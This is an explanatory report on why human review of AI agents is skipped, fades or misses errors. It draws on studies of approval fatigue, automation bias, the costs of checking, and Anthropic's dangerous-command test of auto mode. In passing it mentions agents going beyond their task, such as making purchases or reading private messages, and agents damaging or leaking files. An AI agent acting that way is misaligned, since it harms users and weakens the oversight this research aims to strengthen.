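# Checking the Work of AI Agents: Why Human Review Is Skipped, Fades and Misses Errors

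## What the person in the loop is asked to do

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line, with little human input between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop: the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and can pause the loop at a checkpoint until a person approves the next step.

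Such a checkpoint is one version of the "human in the loop", an arrangement in which a person must approve, review or be able to stop what an automated system does. Vendors recommend it, and the EU's AI Act includes it in its rules for high-risk systems. The phrase covers very different work. It can describe someone who clicks "allow" forty times in an afternoon, someone who reads the finished report, or someone who watches a screen for problems. Each needs different information at a different time to be effective.

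### One expense claim, three jobs

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the expense in the company's system. The system rejects a hotel charge because it exceeds the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. The employee agrees, and the agent continues.

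The employee has just approved a single action by answering an approval prompt. This kind of prompt takes little work to answer well, because the employee only has to judge whether a file is safe to open, an amount is right or a claim may go out. Users of Anthropic's products can set each kind of action to run freely, need approval or stay blocked, so the employee might let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval for every invitation. Thirty receipts can mean thirty prompts, though, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. To address this in programming work, Anthropic offers a setting called Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its whole plan and the user edits and approves it once. The user can then focus on the strategy, where their attention is probably more useful. But the employee would approve the plan before the hotel charge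 had bounced, so nobody would have approved the agent's improvised response.

The employee reviews finished work after the last receipt, by opening the filed claim and comparing it with the paper receipts. Passi and Singh (2026) call this post-hoc auditing in *The Oversight Fallacy*, and their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why checking only the result may not be enough. Researchers there gave an agent recordings of fruit flies and asked how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team found the fault only by going back over how the agent had worked. The same could happen with the expense claim. If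 the agent read the cap from last year's policy and the hotel charge happened to satisfy both years' rules, the claim would be correct, but the agent might get the next one wrong.

To go back over an agent's work, a person reads the trace, the record the agent shows of its plan, steps, tool use and stated reasons. Traces are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

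The remaining job is to watch a run and step in when necessary. The employee follows the trace as it grows, notices the agent opening last year's policy and stops it before it files anything. Approval and watching both happen during the run, and Passi and Singh group them together. But the agent prompts the person when it needs approval, while a watcher has to recognize without a prompt when to interrupt the agent. Passi and Singh judge live monitoring harder than auditing because the watcher has to follow the same large amount of detail in limited time.

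Some users do watch their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users approved fewer actions one by one. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is a fair reading, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors passed while nobody was looking. Some interruptions also had other purposes than correcting errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks the agent stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, so a good part of the checking starts only if the agent detects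 its own uncertainty, which it may not do when it is working from an outdated figure.

Developers choose how a product divides the work among these jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of letting it rise with the agent's capabilities.

### Where the idea comes from

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts. In machine learning, people label data or correct a model's output, and developers train the system on the corrections. The user of an agent now has all of these roles. Our employee has to catch the mistake and authorise the filing,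 and the employee's clicks may become training data. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the employee is both overseeing the agent and trying to get the receipts done, because someone trying to finish a task has a reason to approve the agent's work that a dedicated supervisor does not.

The classic warning about this arrangement predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including diagnosing faults and taking over a process that has already gone wrong. These tasks require more skill than usual, but the operator gets less practice than before because the machine handles the routine work people used to learn from. The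 operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Bainbridge argued that an operator who only monitors a computer has an impossible task. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what the person should judge them by. Making operators keep a log would not solve the problem, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

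Bainbridge's argument rests on engineering experience and scattered studies rather than an experiment, and it applies unevenly to AI agents. It applies most to watching an agent work, because the agent moves on while the person is still reading. It applies less to reviewing finished work, because a filed claim or a block of code doesn't change during the review and the reviewer can spend hours on it. The point about practice applies to every form of checking, because a person who no longer does the work slowly loses the skill to judge it. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's list with case studies from three fields and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

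### Three ways attention fails

Psychologists have since named several ways in which people supervise machines badly. People often use the names interchangeably, though each describes a different failure.

The oldest finding is that people miss more signals as a long watch goes on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter, reports that this happened to British radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay, though they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he had people watch a clock-like display for an occasional irregular movement of the hand. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In experiments with complicated displays and many sources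 of signals, accuracy barely declined over several hours, although observers missed plenty of signals throughout. Bainbridge was therefore too strict in treating half an hour as a hard limit on human monitoring. An agent's trace is more like a complicated display than a clock hand, so the effect of time may be smaller. But people also detect fewer signals when signals are rare, and much of the decline comes from observers growing less willing to report one as they learn how seldom it occurs. This effect probably does apply to people checking a good agent, because it makes very few errors.

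Complacency is when people who have other things to do check a machine less after it has been running steadily. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the system's reliability. This last result matters a great deal for AI agents, because people hand tasks to them largely so they can do something else.

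Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave one group of students in a flight simulation a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and gave another group only the instruments. The students with the aid knew that it made mistakes and that the instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for the students who had only instruments. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and they followed it 3.92 times on average. They estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82% when it was really 94%, so overestimating its reliability cannot explain these errors. The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 events against 84 without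 it, so the result is not a reason to remove the aid. It does show that the students were a much weaker safeguard against the aid's errors than they could have been using their instruments.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Both occurred in experts as well as beginners.

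### How much happens between one decision and the next

The operators in these studies had a handful of gauges. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an idea of what the user of an agent has instead, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. These percentages give every decision equal weight, although an execution decision can have serious consequences, such as deleting a file.

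Each user message set off about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, along with about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four such turns, for a total of some forty actions and nearly 10,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, the words alone would take forty minutes to read, and code is slower to read than prose. The agent works much faster. In Anthropic's earlier study, half of all turns finished within about 45 seconds. Users who know their subject well are best able to check the output, but they also have the most to read. Sessions that the classifier rated expert produced 3,200 words per message, compared with roughly 600 for novices.

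Human review is increasingly the slowest step in work with agents, and it sets the pace for the rest. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a software product without writing any code by hand. In five months, three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code. The agents submitted the work in about 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to the product. That comes to 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, and to review them all, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day. Single runs often lasted over six hours while the engineers slept. "Our bottleneck became human QA [quality assurance] capacity," Lopopolo writes. The team responded by making human review optional and handing almost all of it to other agents. Lopopolo argues that corrections were easy to make and waiting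 held up the work, which may well be true of an internal test product, but a payment that has left the bank is not easy to correct.

The person in the loop usually has their own task to finish, a trace too long to read, and an agent that is right often enough that checking feels like a waste of time. Nobody can vouch for every step under those conditions. They might instead judge a plan before work starts, stop to consider the few actions that can't be undone, read the final product properly, or check a sample line by line. What can a reviewer realistically deliver in the hours available, and is it worth the time spent?

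## Deciding how much to check, and why skipping often pays

The time a person spends checking an agent's work limits how much time the agent can save, however good it is. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With an agent, the person spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking the result. Even if the result never needs fixing, the job takes P + L + V minutes, so the person can work at most H/(P + L + V) times faster. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that this is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If a task takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to check, no agent can make the person more than four times faster unless they change how they check.

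In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected real tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and asked experts to compare AI models' attempts with a professional's, without telling them which was which. On 220 of these tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work (H), and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt (V). GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, took about four and a half minutes per task, 90 times faster than the professional. The experts preferred its version to the professional's 39% of the time.

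Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a professional reviewed every draft and redid the task by hand whenever the draft fell short. The 90-fold advantage shrank to 1.12-fold with one attempt per task and 1.39-fold with repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, an older model whose drafts won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner without AI. These figures are calculated from averages, and nobody timed the whole workflow.

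Lijo uses the same figures to calculate the maximum speedup. Generating and reviewing a draft takes about 113.5 minutes, so even a perfect model working at GPT-5's speed would give a speedup of only 404 divided by 113.5, or about 3.6, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing. The true speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.6, depending mostly on how long a failed draft takes to fix. Assuming that the expert redoes it from scratch is harsh, since other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar". The review time is also an approximation, because the graders were comparing rival versions, not deciding whether to send one to a client. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but a better model only moves the speedup closer to the maximum. If 80% of drafts passed review, the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.1.

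### What supervision costs at work

Anthropic's employees run several agents at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond.

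Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read what their agents wrote in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute (reported in Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of that output is probably intermediate text that nobody needs to read closely. But the estimate covers only reading, and a reviewer who wants to know whether a figure is right also has to look it up.

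Employees also spend time organising the supervision. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing their work or building dashboards to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22% of sessions. One engineer complained to the researchers that agents raise trivial and serious problems with the same urgency, like children who call for help the same way whether they need a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Someone has to sort these requests before answering them.

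Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and outsiders can't reproduce its results because it published only aggregate figures. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, the researchers measured quality by comparing code written by agents with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted it. That is reassuring about errors someone noticed, but the comparison doesn't measure errors nobody has found yet or how much review the code had needed first.

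Output at Anthropic has risen by more than GDPval's ceiling of 3.6 times would seem to allow. According to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, the amount of code a typical engineer there merges each day grew eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was about four times the output. People judge their own speedup badly. Lijo notes that developers in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were wrong about theirs by about 40 percentage points. But even a true fourfold gain would not contradict the ceiling, which applies to GDPval's tasks and to a person who spends 109 minutes checking each draft. People can exceed it by checking faster or by checking less, and output figures don't show which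 they did.

Companies can easily leave the hours spent checking an agent's work out of their reports of how long a task took. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would have done better to have the person write the documents. The example is hypothetical, but the incentive Hall describes is familiar. A company that wants to show off its agent will report the three minutes and omit the verification time.

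### How long a check should take

The ceiling formula takes the checking time V as given. To work out how long a sensible reviewer should spend, Lijo borrows from search theory, which Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains an error and the reviewer reads steadily with no idea where it is. In every minute, the reviewer has the same chance of finding it if they haven't found it already. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then

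1 − exp(−V/k),

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. This chance is the reviewer's catch rate. If k is five minutes, the reviewer catches 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each further minute achieves less than the one before.

Whether another minute is worth spending depends on what it might save. An escaped error, one that passes review and reaches whoever uses the work, costs c minutes to deal with later. An error found in review costs R minutes to repair. Each catch therefore saves c − R minutes. The agent's error rate, q, is the share of its outputs that contain a mistake that matters. The first minute of checking finds one with a probability of roughly q/k and so saves about q(c − R)/k minutes. If that is less than one minute, the reviewer shouldn't start. The break-even error rate is therefore

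k/(c − R).

Above that rate, the reviewer should go on until another minute of checking saves only a minute, which happens after

k × ln(error rate / break-even rate)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes (ten hours) to unwind if it escapes. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table below shows the formulas' results for agents of different quality. The last column is the total time spent on checking, repairs and unwinding escaped errors.

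| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 8.5 | 11.6 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 | 3.0 min |

The number of escaped errors stays the same in the first four rows because, as the agent improves, the reviewer checks less and misses a larger share of a smaller number of errors. Until the agent is good enough to go unchecked, improving it saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape. The time saved also grows slowly. Cutting the error rate to a tenth shortens the check by about eleven and a half minutes, whether the rate falls from 90% to 9% or from 10% to 1%.

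Making errors easier to find does more for quality. If better sources or tests halved the search time to two and a half minutes, the reviewer of an agent with a 10% error rate would need about eight minutes instead of 12, and half as many errors would escape. Higher stakes call for longer checks, but not proportionally longer ones. If an escaped error wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the best check would take about 24 minutes instead of 12.

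All these times assume that the reviewer knows the error rate. Over-trust is the belief that an agent errs less often than it does. A reviewer who thinks the agent errs in 1% of drafts when it errs in 10% checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and catches 15% of the errors instead of 92%. The shorter check and fewer repairs save the reviewer about 12 minutes per draft. But about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, and the extra errors add almost 46 minutes of work per draft later on. The overall loss is 33.5 minutes per task, although a timesheet would show a gain. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks the agent is ten times worse than it is, will check for too long, but the net loss is only about seven minutes.

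Some evidence from people fits this pattern. Lijo re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen because it looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer later with less than about 47 minutes of work, which is longer than the whole task took by hand. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have known the risk but seen little at stake in an experiment. Lijo accepts that the data can't separate these explanations.

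Lijo, an independent researcher and the preprint's sole author, mainly applies Koopman's mathematics of search to AI. The preprint's only new experiment used AI reviewers, so nobody has yet tested the formulas on people. The model also simplifies by assuming that a draft contains at most one important error, that there are no false alarms, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer commits to a fixed amount of checking in advance. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule no longer held and the rate of escaped errors drifted, but over-trust never made the work slower or cleaner. I would treat the minutes in the table as illustrations and put more weight on the directions of the effects.

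### When someone else pays for the mistake

In the example so far, the reviewer counts all 600 minutes lost to an escaped error. At work, much of that lost time usually falls on a colleague, a customer or the employer. If the reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, their own break-even rate is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If the agent errs in 10% of drafts, the reviewer's best choice is then not to check at all, even if they know the risk exactly.

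A reviewer who skips the check expects to lose six minutes per draft to escaped errors. The 12-minute check that is best for everyone would take nearly 14 minutes of the reviewer's time, including repairs and the few errors that still escape. Skipping therefore saves the reviewer about eight minutes per draft, but it raises the total time lost from 18 minutes to 60, and the increase falls on other people. With a worse agent, the reviewer would start checking again, but only enough to bring escaped errors down to 10% of drafts, while the organisation would want 0.85%. A reviewer who loses 15 minutes or less per escaped error has no reason to check even a draft that is certain to be wrong.

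Companies that use agents describe something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, describes what interviewees called "Claude grenades", the long documents that heavy AI users send colleagues without condensing them, such as seven pages of generated instructions for the IT team. Huxiu estimates that the sender may spend a few seconds on such a document and the recipient more than ten minutes working out what the sender meant. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is, but in each, the person who could have checked most easily left the work to someone else.

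Some bank staff also see incentives as a problem. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and information, asked 230 US bank professionals to name the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards. American Banker reports that the most common answer was automation bias (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%). The two are hard to tell apart, because a reviewer who defers to the agent out of habit and one who has calculated that checking isn't worth the effort both click "approve".

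*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies the same conflict for a worker who can also do the task by hand. The worker decides whether to delegate and how much effort to put into checking, weighing the chance of success against the effort. The employer has a larger stake in success and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. The worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. The choice depends on how efficiently the worker does the task and how good they are at finding the agent's errors.

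In the settings that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the agent 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Delegating without a check lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 points on average. A worker who is too bad at finding errors for checking to be worth the effort will do the task by hand if that takes 1.3 points of effort. If it takes 1.5 points, the worker will delegate it unchecked and gain 0.1 points. The employer then loses 2.6 points through the extra failures and gets back only 0.45 through the saved effort.

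Two nearly identical workers can therefore behave in opposite ways, one working by hand and the other delegating, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why accountability can fail suddenly. Under the paper's definitions, however, checking effort shrinks smoothly to zero as a worker approaches the threshold between checked and unchecked delegation, so an organisation that measured review times would see them shorten before they disappeared. Even the jump from working by hand to delegating gives way to partial delegation when Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the amount delegated.

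A better agent can make the employer worse off in this model. When the agent's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who loses 0.8 points by making an effort now gains by delegating the task unchecked instead of doing it by hand. The agent still fails more often than the worker did, and the employer ends up about one point worse off. But workers who are good at finding errors delegate, check and correct, which gives the employer better results than either the worker or the agent would have produced alone. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, similarly says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but its value depends on the user's skill in evaluating it.

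Huang and colleagues also show how to fit their model to real data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' diagnosis on every condition in 17 cases. With an AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time per case. The AI alone did so in 14. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference of two cases between working alone and working with the AI could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a test.

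Both models describe a reviewer who calculates correctly and never gets tired or distracted, so their shared conclusion implies that training people out of automation bias would not be enough. An employer would also have to make errors quicker to find or change what reviewers gain or lose by checking, for instance by rewarding visible verification.

### How many clean results it takes to stop

Checking isn't worthwhile when an agent's error rate is below the break-even rate, so an organisation might reasonably want to stop once its agent is good enough. But it can only learn the agent's error rate on the organisation's own work by auditing drafts thoroughly. In Lijo's example, the break-even rate is 0.85% of drafts. If the agent erred exactly that often, the chance of n clean drafts in a row would be (1 − 0.0085)^n, which falls below 5% after about 352 drafts. The organisation therefore needs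 about 352 audits without a single error to be 95% confident that its agent errs less often than that. As a rule of thumb, the number of audits needed is three divided by the break-even rate.

Ordinary reviews count towards the total only if they are thorough. A reviewer who believes the error rate is about 1% will check for under a minute and catch 15% of errors, so a long run of drafts that pass such a check is little evidence of the agent's reliability. A 15-minute audit would catch 95%, and 352 of them would take 88 hours. A good agent may fail the test. One that errs in 0.5% of drafts, well below break-even, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row, and one that errs in 0.1% has a 70% chance. If an audit finds an error, the organisation has to audit many more drafts to reach the same confidence.

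The result also applies only to the kind of task audited and, strictly speaking, only to the version of the agent that did the work. If an escaped error loses the organisation 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the best check takes only about twice as long, but the organisation needs almost 3,600 clean audits before it can stop. For rare and serious mistakes, few organisations will collect that much evidence about one kind of task.

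A reviewer who bears a tenth of the cost needs far less evidence to stop checking. With a personal break-even error rate of 10%, 29 clean drafts in a row are enough to justify stopping at the same level of confidence. But an agent that errs in 3% of drafts, more than three times the organisation's break-even rate, has about a 41% chance of producing such a run.

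## How checking fades into automatic approval

Reviewers tend to check a little less each week until they approve whatever the agent asks. Few count clean results and then decide to stop checking. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue showed up within weeks, and that the more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each.

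### From reading to no review

A developer might ask an agent to fix a fault in a program. Before running a short Python script, the agent shows the command and asks for permission. At first the developer reads the command and works out what it will do. After a dozen similar prompts, the developer skims for a file name or a familiar word, and later clicks "yes" as soon as the prompt appears. Then the developer picks "don't ask again", and next adds a rule to the settings file that lets the agent run any Python script. Eventually the developer starts each session with the permission checks switched off. People can skip steps or go back, and many stop partway.

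Usage logs record the same click whether someone reads a request, skims it or approves it blindly, so the evidence on these early steps comes from asking people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

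Claude Code's logs show that users approve nearly all of the agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Fatigue may explain some of the rise. But the agents also improved in those months, and the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group, because some users had moved to auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks actions for them. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention either, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

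The later steps are easier to measure. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions that start programs and manage files) without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These figures can't be read as successive steps, because the 62% includes people who clicked the option only once, while the 25% counts sessions, which gives heavy users more weight.

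The rules are often broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows Python also lets the agent delete files or send them elsewhere. A developer who adds such a rule only to stop confirming test scripts therefore loses nearly all the protection the prompts provided.

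Users turn on full automatic approval more often as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers Anthropic's usage research, reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

People who review finished code also tend to approve more over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of pull requests written by agents and found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. The agents' proposals had not become smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so a general softening of standards doesn't explain the rise. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval, while the date added little. About a third of the reviewers did not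 follow the trend, and some of the extra approvals may have been correct, since reviewers can learn which objections aren't worth making.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned the same developers twice. One said they had been far more cautious with AI coding tools six months earlier, but another was now spending more time considering whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable.

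### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous requests people approve, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore used a known dangerous command in a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to the dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

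The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
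| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the 937 the check stopped alone. Testers refused 5% of the 116 commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If they had been equally likely to notice any of the commands, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Testers apparently tended to miss the same commands as the check, so a person is poorly suited to catching what this particular check misses.

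Testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the study's most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can explain only part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed five commands in six. They may have brought a habit of clicking from their own work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to care. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the fastest workers, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

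The 13.6% should not be read as a working developer's catch rate. The testers did not know the code's owners, approving a command could not hurt them, and anyone who assumed the test environment was safe had some reason to let a strange command run. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement omits how often the testers and the check refused harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic had conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action.

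Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never going to produce safe behaviour. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the automated check would have let through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, especially those about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

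People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the job, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the job and allowed 94% of the actions it required.

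Their prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. A developer may see 18 prompts in a morning, none of which matters. The two studies also measured different things. Overreach in Yan's study was often mild, and 30 of the 34 people approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they were happy for the assistant to make it. Still, the comparison shows that people can judge an agent's requests.

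### Why plans still get a reading

Anthropic found that the same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users who click through commands evidently still read some of what the agent asks them to approve.

Approval prompts differ in how much they give the user to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how products present their requests and found that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which carries far less and may give even a careful reader nothing useful. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that asks to build a program with a standard command. If a component of the program is malicious, the build can read the user's login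 key and change the user's settings, but the prompt will show only the ordinary build command. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both problems.

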